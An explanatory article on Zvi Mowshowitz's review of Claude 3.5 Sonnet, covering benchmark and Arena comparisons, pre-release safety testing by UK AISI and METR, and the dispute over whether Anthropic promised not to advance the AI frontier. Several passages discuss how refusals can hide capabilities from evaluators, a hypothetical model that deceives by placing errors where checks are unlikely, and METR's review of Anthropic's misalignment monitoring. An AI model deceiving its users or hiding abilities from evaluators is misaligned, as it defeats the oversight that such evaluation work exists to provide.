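# Zvi Mowshowitz's review of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the dispute over Anthropic advancing the AI frontier

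## The post and the model it reviewed

Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reviews a large language model, an AI system that answers questions and writes text and code. He published it on 24 June 2024, four days after Anthropic released the model. Mowshowitz covers AI on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, through a weekly series and long reviews of new models, and he was still doing so in 2026.

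Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 (Goldman 2024, *Anthropic's rivalry with OpenAI heats up*). By mid-2024 its main competitors were OpenAI, which had released GPT-4o in May, and Google, with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Anthropic's strongest model was Claude 3 Opus, which in March had edged past GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, by 1253 points to 1251, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking*. The top models were close, and it was normal for the lead to change every few months.

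The frontier is the highest level of capability among AI models at a given time. The public frontier counts only released models, so a company advances it by releasing a model more capable than any the public can already use. Several people believed Anthropic had promised not to do this, so whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet advanced the public frontier mattered more than it would have for another company's model.

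Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first issued in September 2023, sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASL). Models with more dangerous capabilities are placed at higher levels, which require stricter safeguards. Anthropic put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at ASL-2, the level for models that in its judgement pose no risk of catastrophic harm. The UK's AI Safety Institute also tested the model before release.

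Mowshowitz thought anyone who wanted to converse with a language model should use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, except people who needed something smaller, for whom he suggested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and people who needed open weights, meaning a model they could download and run themselves. He had already narrowly preferred Opus to GPT-4o for his own purposes, and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet he no longer thought the choice was close. Speed and price were a large part of the appeal. Anthropic said the model ran twice as fast as Opus, which matched his experience, and charged $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output (a token is a word or a piece of one).

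He also described Artifacts, a window beside the conversation where Claude could put a document, a piece of code or a working web page. He had not tried it yet and relied on other people's reports. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) had tried it, and in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* he described asking for an app to teach him about Mandelbrot fractals and getting "spectacular" results. Willison thought on release day that the model was probably the best available, so Mowshowitz was not alone in his high opinion of it.

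### How far the model advanced the frontier

Earlier in the year, people had argued over whether Claude 3 Opus had meaningfully advanced the public frontier. Mowshowitz wrote that there was "no doubt" Claude 3.5 Sonnet had. Whether he was right depends on what one means by an advance. A model can score higher on tests, be more useful to the people who work with it, or deliver the same quality for less money.

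Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, the technical summary published with the release, lists scores for both Claude and GPT-4o on eleven tests. Claude scored higher on eight of them.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge, same prompting) | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| MATH (mathematical problems) | 71.1% | 76.6% |
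| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 92.0% | 90.2% |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 91.6% | 90.5% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 87.1 | 83.4 |
| MMMU (questions about images) | 68.3% | 69.1% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 67.7% | 63.8% |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| ChartQA (charts) | 90.8% | 85.7% |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 95.2% | 92.8% |

Several of these gaps are a point or two, and Anthropic took the GPT-4o column from OpenAI's publications, so each company had tested its own model. Anthropic also claimed a new record on MMLU, but it got its best score, 90.4%, by first giving the model five worked examples. With the prompting that OpenAI had used, Claude scored slightly below GPT-4o.

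Outside testers disagreed about whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than GPT-4o. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) drew many of its questions from recent competitions, papers and news articles, so that models were less likely to have seen the answers in training, and scored the replies automatically. Claude got 58.2 overall and the May version of GPT-4o got 52.6, with the widest gap in coding (60.8 against 49.4). *OlympicArena Medal Ranks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used problems at the level of international science olympiads and put GPT-4o slightly ahead, with 40.47% to Claude's 39.24%. Claude scored higher in physics, chemistry and biology but five points lower in mathematics. That ranking is dated 23 June 2024, one day before Mowshowitz ruled out doubt about Claude's lead.

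The results are least settled in mathematics. GPT-4o led on MATH and on the olympiad problems, but White and colleagues found Claude ahead by seven points.

The best single summary of the scores came later, from the research group Epoch AI, which merges many benchmarks into one index. Its *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* page gives the model 130 points, against 128 for GPT-4o, 126 for Opus and 125 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. That was the highest score among the 60 models Epoch tracked at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release. (As of December 2026 the top score is 173, and the best models can handle tasks that take a person more than 17 hours, compared with about 11 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.) So Mowshowitz was right about the direction of the difference in scores, though a careful reader could well have had doubts in June 2024.

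The case is stronger for practical work, especially coding. Anthropic built an internal test from real pull requests, which are proposed code changes, to open-source projects. The model received the existing code and a plain-language description of the bug to fix or the feature to add. It could search and edit the files, run its code and correct its mistakes in a closed environment without internet access. A typical task touched three or four files, and the largest touched twenty. Anthropic then ran the project's tests, which the model had never seen, and counted a task as solved only if every test passed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the tasks, Opus 38% and the previous Sonnet 21%.

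This test resembles a programmer's job far more than HumanEval does, and a jump of 26 points between two models released a few months apart is hard to explain as noise. The result is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a much better programmer than Opus, but Anthropic ran the test only on its own models, so it doesn't show how Sonnet compares with GPT-4o. The LiveBench coding score is a better guide to that comparison, and it also favors Sonnet.

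Users' reports also fit this, though they may be weak evidence. Mowshowitz collected praise for an airship design, a translation of Pushkin and an infographic made from a 78-page document. He also quoted a sceptic, Sherjil Ozair, who thought Claude was still only reproducing amazing things that people had already done and posted online.

There is little dispute about price. Willison listed Opus at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, five times the rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4o at $5 and $15. A request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens cost 22.5 cents with Opus, 6.5 cents with GPT-4o and 4.5 cents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A lower price does not advance the frontier as defined above, the highest capability at any price, but it does affect how many people can afford to work near it. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each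 left their largest model alone that spring and released a faster, cheaper one good enough to be the main product.

### The Arena and the 60% estimate

When Mowshowitz wrote, he was still waiting for the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where users ask a question and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. He expected Claude to take first place, "likely by a decent margin", though he added that the Arena had surprised people before. He also guessed at a win rate of about 60%, without naming the opponent. He had just been discussing Anthropic's own trials, in which raters preferred the new model to Opus 82% of the time in law and 73% in finance. So he almost certainly meant Opus, and lowered the figure to allow for the Arena's easier questions and less expert voters.

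The same day, LMSYS, which ran the Arena, announced that Claude ranked first in coding and on hard prompts but second overall, behind GPT-4o, as VentureBeat reported. A reader of the post soon pointed out that Claude's rating was 1271 and GPT-4o's was 1287.

What does a gap of 16 points amount to? The Arena uses the scale of the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings gives an expected share of wins, with a draw as half a win:

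$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

With Claude as A and GPT-4o as B, the exponent is 16/400, or 0.04. Ten to the power 0.04 is about 1.096, and 1/(1 + 1.096) is about 0.477. Claude should therefore win about 48 of every 100 comparisons, which is too close to even for anyone to notice in daily use.

By the same formula, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have needed a lead of about 70 points over Opus to win the 60% of comparisons that Mowshowitz predicted. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *Polyrating*, refitted the Arena's votes from that summer and put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1267, GPT-4o at 1283 and Opus at 1245. Claude's lead over Opus was therefore 22 points, which implies a win rate of 53%. A 70-point lead would have put Claude near 1315 and comfortably in first place, so Mowshowitz's two predictions were consistent with each other, but both were wrong. Even on coding questions,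 where Claude was strongest, the ratings from the paper's fuller model imply a win rate of only about 56% against Opus.

Mowshowitz would have been right about prompts with images. LMSYS's *The Multimodal Arena is Here!* (2024), which reports the Arena's separate ranking for them, lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1209 and Claude 3 Opus at 1084. That gap corresponds to an expected win rate of about 67% for Sonnet over Opus. GPT-4o still ranked higher, at 1226.

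These rankings are an imperfect measure of quality because voters like long answers. Dekoninck and colleagues estimated that length shifted ratings by 41 points on average, at a time when only 50 points separated the first model from the tenth. In August, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added answer length and formatting to the ranking's statistical model as separate factors, so that AI models would get less credit for them. Claude had slipped to sixth place overall by then, and the correction lifted it to fourth. GPT-4o's May version also rose, from fifth to second, so style does not explain why Claude trailed it overall. On hard prompts, the correction moved Claude from second to a tie for first, which put it ahead of the May GPT-4o. LMSYS warned that the method may overcorrect, since an answer is sometimes longer because it is better.

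The Arena results support Mowshowitz's assessment on hard questions and coding, but not on typical questions.

### Puzzles and unchecked answers

Colin Fraser, a frequent critic of claims about language models, asked how Anthropic could claim "substantially improved reasoning" when the model got stuck on problems that a six-year-old could solve. VentureBeat reported that the model had trouble on release day with tic-tac-toe and with comparing 100 pennies to three quarters.

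Mowshowitz answered that people choose such questions because children can do them and language models cannot. Earlier models had failed in the same way, by matching the question to a familiar pattern that did not fit. He gave Anthropic credit for not training the model on these examples just to avoid looking foolish. He added that everyone knows of someone who could not do something basic and still got rich or became the boss.

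The point about selection is sound, since a list of failures that people hunted for is weak evidence of how often a model fails. But it doesn't quite answer Fraser's question, which was what "improved reasoning" means if the model still fails in these ways. A fairer test would use problems that weren't chosen to make the model look bad. *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (2025) compared Opus and the new Sonnet on logic problems with false premises and irrelevant statements mixed in. With an ordinary prompt, Opus got 83% and Sonnet 80%, a difference within the margin of error. With explicit instructions and step-by-step reasoning, Opus got 84% and Sonnet 72%. This was a preliminary experiment on one kind of problem, and Sonnet did better on GPQA and most other tests. Still, the improvement was an average, and the older model was better on some reasoning tasks.

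The holes were temporary. On SimpleBench, a set of everyday questions with a catch, Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 28% and Opus at 24%. The best score by December 2026 was 95%.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he often had the model explain machine-learning papers to him. He said it made mistakes, but probably fewer than he did when skimming, and it was much faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, asked how he verified the answers. Leike replied that he sometimes looked at the paper but often didn't.

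Mowshowitz asked what else the answer could be. People also make mistakes when they skim or read a paper, so a faster and more accurate method is worth using, with a check where a mistake would matter. He acknowledged that the habit leaves people exposed if a model one day deceives them, whether because of the model itself, its maker or an attacker. Occasional checks give a fair idea of how many errors remain in the unchecked answers if those errors are random, but a model that misled on purpose could put its errors where people were least likely to look.

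### What he expected next

Mowshowitz ended by forecasting how long Claude would stay in the lead. He thought only Google or OpenAI could challenge it soon. He did not expect OpenAI to improve much on GPT-4o's core intelligence before it finished the model then in training, which he thought might be called GPT-5. He thought Google could pass Claude before GPT-5 or Claude 3.5 Opus arrived, but probably would not.

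The forecast about OpenAI held for less than three months. A new version of GPT-4o took first place on the Arena in August with 1314 points, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard*. In September OpenAI released o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering. White and colleagues scored o1-preview at 64.7, well above Claude's 58.2, although Claude kept a ten-point lead in coding. GPT-5 did not come out until August 2025.

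Google did overtake Claude in the Arena, where an experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro was leading in August until the new GPT-4o displaced it. On LiveBench, Google's experimental versions were still behind Claude in November. Whether the claim that nobody else would pose a threat held up also depends on the measure. Grok-2, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was above Claude in the Arena's raw ranking in August and just below it once LMSYS had corrected for style.

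Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, which it had announced for later in 2024 along with a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Mowshowitz had treated Opus as one of the two releases likely to end Sonnet's run. In October, Anthropic released a revised Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name. White and colleagues found it barely better overall, at 58.5, but clearly better at coding, at 67.1. By November, Anthropic had removed the mention of Opus from its website. Willison (2024) quoted a Bloomberg report in which a spokesperson called this a marketing decision. According to the report, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, still planned to release the model but would not give a date. Anthropic's next Opus model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025.

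## What the test before release could show

Mowshowitz picked out two pieces of safety news in the release: the model's ASL-2 rating and the test by the UK's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025). He took the rating to mean that none of the model's capabilities was too worrying yet.

Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model's safety before its public release. How much it can show depends partly on who runs the test, since a developer knows its own model best but also wants to sell it. It also depends on which version is tested, because the company may keep training the model afterwards. Some testers can only send prompts to the version customers will use, while others get one with its safeguards turned off. A bad result may or may not oblige the company to delay the release.

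### The agreement at Bletchley Park

The UK government took up the idea in November 2023, when it hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In his *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Rishi Sunak complained that only the companies had so far tested the safety of new models. He announced a "landmark agreement" for governments and companies to work together on testing models before release. He welcomed the companies' decision to give the UK deeper access to their models, and said the new institute would try to be ready for the generation due in 2024.

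The text behind the speech is much vaguer. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and shared an "ambition" to put the outcomes into practice. The statement does not commit any company to giving a particular model to a particular tester by a particular date. Governments accept a growing role in ensuring outside evaluations of models "developed within their countries". Under that wording, Claude, an American model, was mainly the US government's responsibility. The UK government's press release presented the statement as a move away from leaving safety solely to the companies, but did not list anything they had to do.

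The vagueness began to matter in the spring of 2024. Anthropic released the Claude 3 models in March without testing by the UK institute. In April Politico reported, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta had not given the institute access to their next models either. Only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had let it test before release. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", though he said the company was working with the institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg of Meta objected to companies "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction, and said that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute.

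Some critics thought the companies had broken a promise, and others replied that the published statement contained none. The critics' best evidence is that Sunak publicly described an agreement and that the companies did not deny making one when reporters asked. The companies may well have given some assurance in conversation, but nobody published its terms, which makes it hard to hold them to it. The fair charge against Anthropic in March 2024 is that it had ignored the spirit of the summit.

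### What Anthropic tested

By June, Anthropic had done the pre-release testing that Clark had called difficult. It described the tests in the model card addendum's safety section, which is about a page long.

The RSP then in force (Anthropic rewrote it in 2026) required a full set of evaluations whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not reach that threshold, so Anthropic did not have to repeat the full protocol it had run on Claude 3 Opus. This is a little odd, given how far the model had outperformed Opus on the company's own coding tasks. The threshold is based on what goes into a model, and a model can gain a dangerous ability without reaching it.

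Anthropic tested the model anyway, and pointed to voluntary commitments it had made to the White House, the G7 and the Seoul AI summit to do targeted testing before any major release. The tests covered three kinds of risk:

- For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic ran automated tests of knowledge and measured how much the model helped non-experts with related tasks.
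- For cybersecurity, it used capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver has to find and exploit a weakness in a practice system.
- For autonomy, it checked whether the model could write code of professional quality that passed tests set in advance.

Anthropic set a numerical "threshold of concern" for each area beforehand. It deliberately set these thresholds low, so that a model would cross them before reaching the dangerous capabilities that require ASL-3. If the model had crossed one, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the heads of the evaluations and outside experts would have met to decide whether to test further or strengthen the safeguards. The model did better than Opus in areas relevant to these risks but crossed no threshold, and Anthropic classified it as ASL-2.

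Setting the thresholds in advance was good practice because it makes a bad result harder to explain away. But Anthropic published neither the thresholds nor the scores, so readers cannot tell how far below the thresholds the model scored.

### Refusals and the helpful-only model

Refusals make it hard to measure a model's knowledge. If a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 dangerous questions but refuses 90 of the 100, regardless of whether it can answer them, it will get about six right. An evaluator who looks only at the score would conclude that the model has very little dangerous knowledge, even though it can answer 60 of the questions. If its safeguards fail, the model could give the answers it refused to give during the test.

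Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused harmful requests more often than Opus and harmless ones less often. It refused 96.4% of a set of toxic requests drawn from real conversations, compared with 92.0% for Opus. On XSTest, which consists partly of harmless questions that sound harmful, it wrongly refused 1.7%, compared with 8.3% for Opus. Mowshowitz noted both improvements. They were good for customers, but the 96.4% refusal rate also means that an outsider asking dangerous questions would mostly have been refused.

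The usual remedy is to test a helpful-only model, one trained to help without refusing. Evaluators measure what it can do, then test the safeguards separately on the version for sale. Anthropic did not report testing a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Instead, it measured how often the model refused in each subject and used internal research techniques to estimate how a helpful-only version would have scored. The company admitted that this estimate might be too low, since a model with safety training may hedge its answers on a worrying subject even when it doesn't refuse. The ASL-2 rating therefore rested partly on an estimate that, if wrong, made the model look safer than it was.

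### What the outside testers had to work with

UK AISI tested a near-final version of the model and shared its results with the US AI Safety Institute, under an agreement the two governments had made that spring. METR, a research group that evaluates how well AI systems can act on their own, did what Anthropic called an "initial exploration". Anthropic did not report what either group found, how long they had, or what access they got.

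Mowshowitz called the UK test "very good news", especially after Clark's remark. With both Google DeepMind and Anthropic now submitting models, he hoped that OpenAI and others would feel pressure to do the same. He was less happy with how little Anthropic had published, and noted that Google had released much more about Gemini 1.5. He doubted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had any safety problem, but complained that Anthropic had missed a chance to set a better precedent.

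That complaint holds up well. The autonomy scores came from coding tasks much like those Anthropic had described at length elsewhere in the document, so the reasons for keeping some details of weapons tests private hardly apply to them.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the safety practices of AI companies, thought that UK AISI had probably received only the shallowest kind of access. He reasoned that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access, and that it had called its techniques for getting past refusals "internal". Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside groups turn its safety filters down or off. He worried that testers with shallow access would miss dangerous abilities that users, with far more time and better methods, would find later.

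Stein-Perlman's guess was reasonable but unproven. He was reasoning from what Anthropic had left out, which works only if the company would normally have included it. A company that had given good access would have a motive to say so. But Anthropic also left out its own scores, which were good news too, since all of them fell below the thresholds. The word "internal" shows who developed or used the techniques, but not whether UK AISI had some other way around the refusals.

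His worry about shallow access is sound whether or not the guess was right. Testers who can only use the finished product may still find an obvious danger, and they learn how the safeguards behave in practice. But if they find nothing, they have no good way to tell whether there was nothing to find or the model refused.

### Whether other companies followed

The next test was much more open. In November 2024 the US and UK institutes published results for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released on 22 October. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), this was the first time the institutes had shared results from parallel tests of a model before its release. They ran "separate but complementary" tests of the model's biological, cyber and software capabilities and its safety, and gave Anthropic their findings before the launch.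 For biology, only the US institute published its results.

UK AISI reported that the model solved 36% of "apprentice"-level cyber tasks, while the best comparison model solved 29%. On software engineering the figures were 66% and 64%. The US institute asked the model to improve other machine-learning systems and scored it on a scale where 100% was the best improvement people had achieved. The model averaged 57%, and the best comparison model averaged 48%. Both institutes also examined the safeguards and found weaknesses like those researchers had already found in other companies' models.

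This was the disclosure Mowshowitz had wanted in June, with scores and something to compare them with. However, the institutes measured the model against other models, not against a level of danger at which Anthropic should hold it back. Their results show that the new Sonnet was somewhat better at hacking than its competitors, but not whether it was too dangerous to release.

OpenAI also came to accept government testing. In 2024, both it and Anthropic made testing agreements with the US government. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described those agreements as still running in updated form, alongside new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In December 2024 the two institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1. Anthropic's example may have helped, but the same governments were seeking both companies' cooperation at the same time, so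 it's hard to credit the June test with much of OpenAI's change.

Mowshowitz had held up Google's openness as the better example, but Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without details of its safety testing. Months later it confirmed to TIME that UK AISI had not had access to the model before the release. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating its international pledges, in a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. According to Fortune (2025), they wanted Google to name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model, with exact dates, and to publish its safety reports on a fixed schedule. They also asked it to count a model as deployed once the public could use it. Google had labelled the March version experimental, and a company that decides when its model counts as deployed can delay anything due by deployment.

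Fortune gave another example of a convenient definition. In 2025, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models scored higher.

### Access in 2026

UK AISI's standing was high in the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but kept it from the public, fearing that the model could find and exploit security flaws around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and it published its findings within six days. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

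Then Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI first, although comparable American organisations did get it. The company did not explain why. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the Financial Times' statement that no company had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. That can't be right if Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 3 counts as a major model. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the decision alarmed British officials, who feared that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI.

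Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The request affected Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, which came out on 22 September. A senior US official justified it by saying "they're American companies", according to a Politico report summarised in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). Clegg had said something similar for Meta two years before. The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

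The interruption lasted only 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) concluded from it in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI depends on goodwill because it has no legal power to make a company share a model. Sunak told The Star that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", but the institute he founded can test only the models they choose to share. By contrast, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for failing to make a model available for evaluation, as CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* explains.

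When UK AISI does get access, it can now test a model much more thoroughly than Stein-Perlman thought it had in 2024. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the institute published in December, describes tests of OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network designed with no deliberate way in. The institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards so that refusals would not hide their abilities. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). This is strong evidence of capability, but a poor guide to how an attack on a well-defended company would go, because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended.

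Even testers with full access run short of time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's admission that the most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview appeared only later, while staff were using it internally under monitoring. Anthropic had added a 24-hour review before that wider use, but long tasks across a network are hard to reproduce in a day. The institute concluded that testing before release is still necessary, but that more of the effort should go into monitoring models once they are in use.

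In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models' misalignment, meaning their pursuit of aims the company did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of the safeguards or training. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ASL-2 rating had also depended on what the model could not do, and that kind of reassurance has to be reassessed for each more capable model.

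Reuters reported this month that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 to carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have to start work before they know which standards to apply.

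## Whether Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier

Companies' voluntary testing commitments are vague but public. People who thought Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier had much less to point to. When some of them complained about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's employees replied that the company had treated advancing the frontier as a consideration but had never made a promise about it. Mowshowitz looked into it and agreed that there had been no promise, but he did not think this cleared the company.

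A company can commit itself more or less firmly. If it says it will never release a model better than the best one on the market, it has made what Mowshowitz calls a hard commitment, and it breaks its word if it then releases such a model. If it says it plans to stay slightly behind, it has stated an intention. It may change its plans, but people who heard the old plan can reasonably expect to hear about the new one. If it says only that it worries about speeding up the race, it has named a consideration, which other considerations can outweigh at every release. If it says nothing definite and lets people believe what they like, it has promised nothing, but it carries some blame if it knows what they believe and gains from it.

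### What Anthropic wrote and what people heard

The best written evidence is Anthropic's March 2023 essay on its strategy, *Core views on AI safety*. *Core views* says that Anthropic generally didn't publish its research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Out of context, the quoted words sound a lot like the promise. On products, Anthropic wrote only that it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, and that it had held Claude back in 2022.

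In the same essay, Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology but thought it could not do vital safety research on models far behind the frontier. It called this "a balancing act". The essay uses the word "commitments" for rules Anthropic had yet to write, under which it would develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. These rules became the RSP. The essay makes no commitment about releases, though it offers a consideration and an example of past restraint.

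Dario Amodei went a little further in a podcast interview that month. He said he did not think Anthropic should be "racing ahead" or building far bigger models than other companies, and that he wanted to do safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". This first-hand public statement suggests that Anthropic meant to stay just behind the leader, but Amodei was only saying what he thought wise at the time.

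The stronger claims come from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, talked to Amodei and came away believing that Anthropic had committed to "not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Moskovitz had heard this himself but was writing from memory. His post was later taken down, though it survives in other people's copies and recollections.

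Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, then described a long talk with Amodei in late October 2022. As Gwern remembered it, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only "second-best" ones, and would wait for a competitor to move before catching up. Gwern thought the releases of Claude 1 and Claude 2 fit this policy, since Claude 2 was clearly weaker than GPT-4. This account is also a first-hand recollection, written well over a year after the talk. Gwern called it a policy, so it may have been closer to an intention than to a promise.

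Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, by contrast, recalled that when he was trying to understand the company's strategy before joining, he never got the impression that it wouldn't advance the state of the art. He understood the strategy as thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety work. His evidence is also first-hand, but it covers only what he heard, not what Amodei told Moskovitz or Gwern.

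### Mowshowitz at three dates

Mowshowitz first addressed the question in March 2024, in his review of Claude 3. He had heard of the promise many times but could not find a source for it. He thought Claude 3 did advance the frontier, but only modestly and at a high price, so it did not flagrantly violate the supposed policy. Even then, he had no doubt that Anthropic had worked hard to imply something untrue.

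By June, after looking further, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had made clear it would seek to avoid advancing the frontier and saw doing so as a cost, but had apparently made no hard promise. He knew of no hard commitments it had broken, but said it had shown a willingness to give impressions of what it intended and then do otherwise. He advised readers to pay close attention to which statements were hard commitments, and complained that Anthropic had more or less stopped communicating.

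He returned to the question on 1 April 2026, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He still allowed that the company might not strictly have promised anything, but he now wrote "I was under that impression", and said Anthropic should have known that many others were too and were making major life decisions because of it. He blamed Anthropic more for the impression than he had two years earlier, now that it was clearly at the frontier and had also gone back on a written policy.

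### The case for a breach of trust

The remaining charge, which does not depend on a promise, is that Anthropic gave people a false impression, knew they were relying on it, and failed to correct it.

There is good evidence that some people got the impression from Anthropic. Moskovitz and Gwern are very different people, and both traced it to Amodei. Mowshowitz also quotes Ruben Bloom, a longtime participant in debates about AI risk, as saying that employees told him in 2022 that Anthropic "commits to not push the frontier". These accounts are not wholly independent, because Gwern spoke up only after Moskovitz had. Memories of such conversations are also unreliable. One person recalled an employee saying that Anthropic meant to stay 18 or 24 months behind, but the employee later denied it. These people probably didn't all imagine the assurance, but nobody can now establish its exact wording.

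The strongest evidence that people relied on talk of not pushing the frontier comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee. He acknowledged in 2026 that such talk had helped to recruit people who worried about safety, and had mattered more for this than the RSP. Gwern said after the Claude 3 release that he would probably stop sharing ideas with Anthropic for a while. The evidence about investors is weaker. Moskovitz invested, but that doesn't show that he did so because of what Amodei told him.

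Anthropic employees who repeated the assurance knew about it, and Amodei knew what he had said, though perhaps not how his listeners took it. From March 2024 the argument was public, and Anthropic's staff were taking part in it. Raymond Arnold, who writes online as Raemon, recalls telling several employees at a social event what Moskovitz had believed. They agreed that it was weird, and the conversation moved on.

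Whether Anthropic corrected the impression is harder to judge. Hubinger thought the RSP had done so in September 2023, since it made safety measures the limit on scaling and did not mention staying behind anyone. Gwern concluded that he should have read it more carefully. But one critic had read the same text as compatible with the old promise, taking it to mean that Anthropic would scale responsibly if it scaled at all. Anthropic was plainer in its announcement of Claude 3, where it wrote that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes, but by then it had released the model. Employees denied the promise when asked, so Mowshowitz goes too far when he sees no sign that anyone tried to correct the record. The correction was late, though, and reached people who had already chosen where to work or whom to support.

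Arnold listed the explanations that he thought people should consider:

- Moskovitz and Gwern read more into Amodei's words than a reasonable bystander would have.
- Amodei communicated poorly, in an understandable way that was nonetheless likely to confuse people.
- He changed his mind, in which case the later denials are closer to lies.
- He chose vague words in order to reassure an important backer without committing himself.
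- He lied to both of them.
- He was deceiving or confusing himself.

Arnold thought even poor communication was serious from someone raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology. He also thought it mattered little which of the worse explanations was true, because each was a reason to discount Amodei's other reassurances.

The dates best fit the explanation that Anthropic changed its mind. Gwern's conversation took place about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off a commercial race. Claude 1 and Claude 2 then stayed behind the leader, as he had expected. Employees later told Arnold that holding back might have been a "de facto" priority a couple of years earlier, though never an explicit policy. If so, Amodei may have described his plans honestly in 2022. Anthropic would then be at fault for letting the plan lapse without telling the people who had heard it, and for some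 of its employees later speaking as if Amodei had said little about it.

Those who suspect deceit point to a leaked investor pitch, in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". One critic argued that Amodei must have lied either to these investors or to Moskovitz. Gwern disagreed, because a company could train the best model without releasing it and hold its improvements in reserve to undercut any newcomer. That would make the pitch compatible with what Amodei told Moskovitz, but it is a strange plan to ask investors to fund, and it doesn't settle what Amodei meant.

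### Samin's indictment and Ngo's reply

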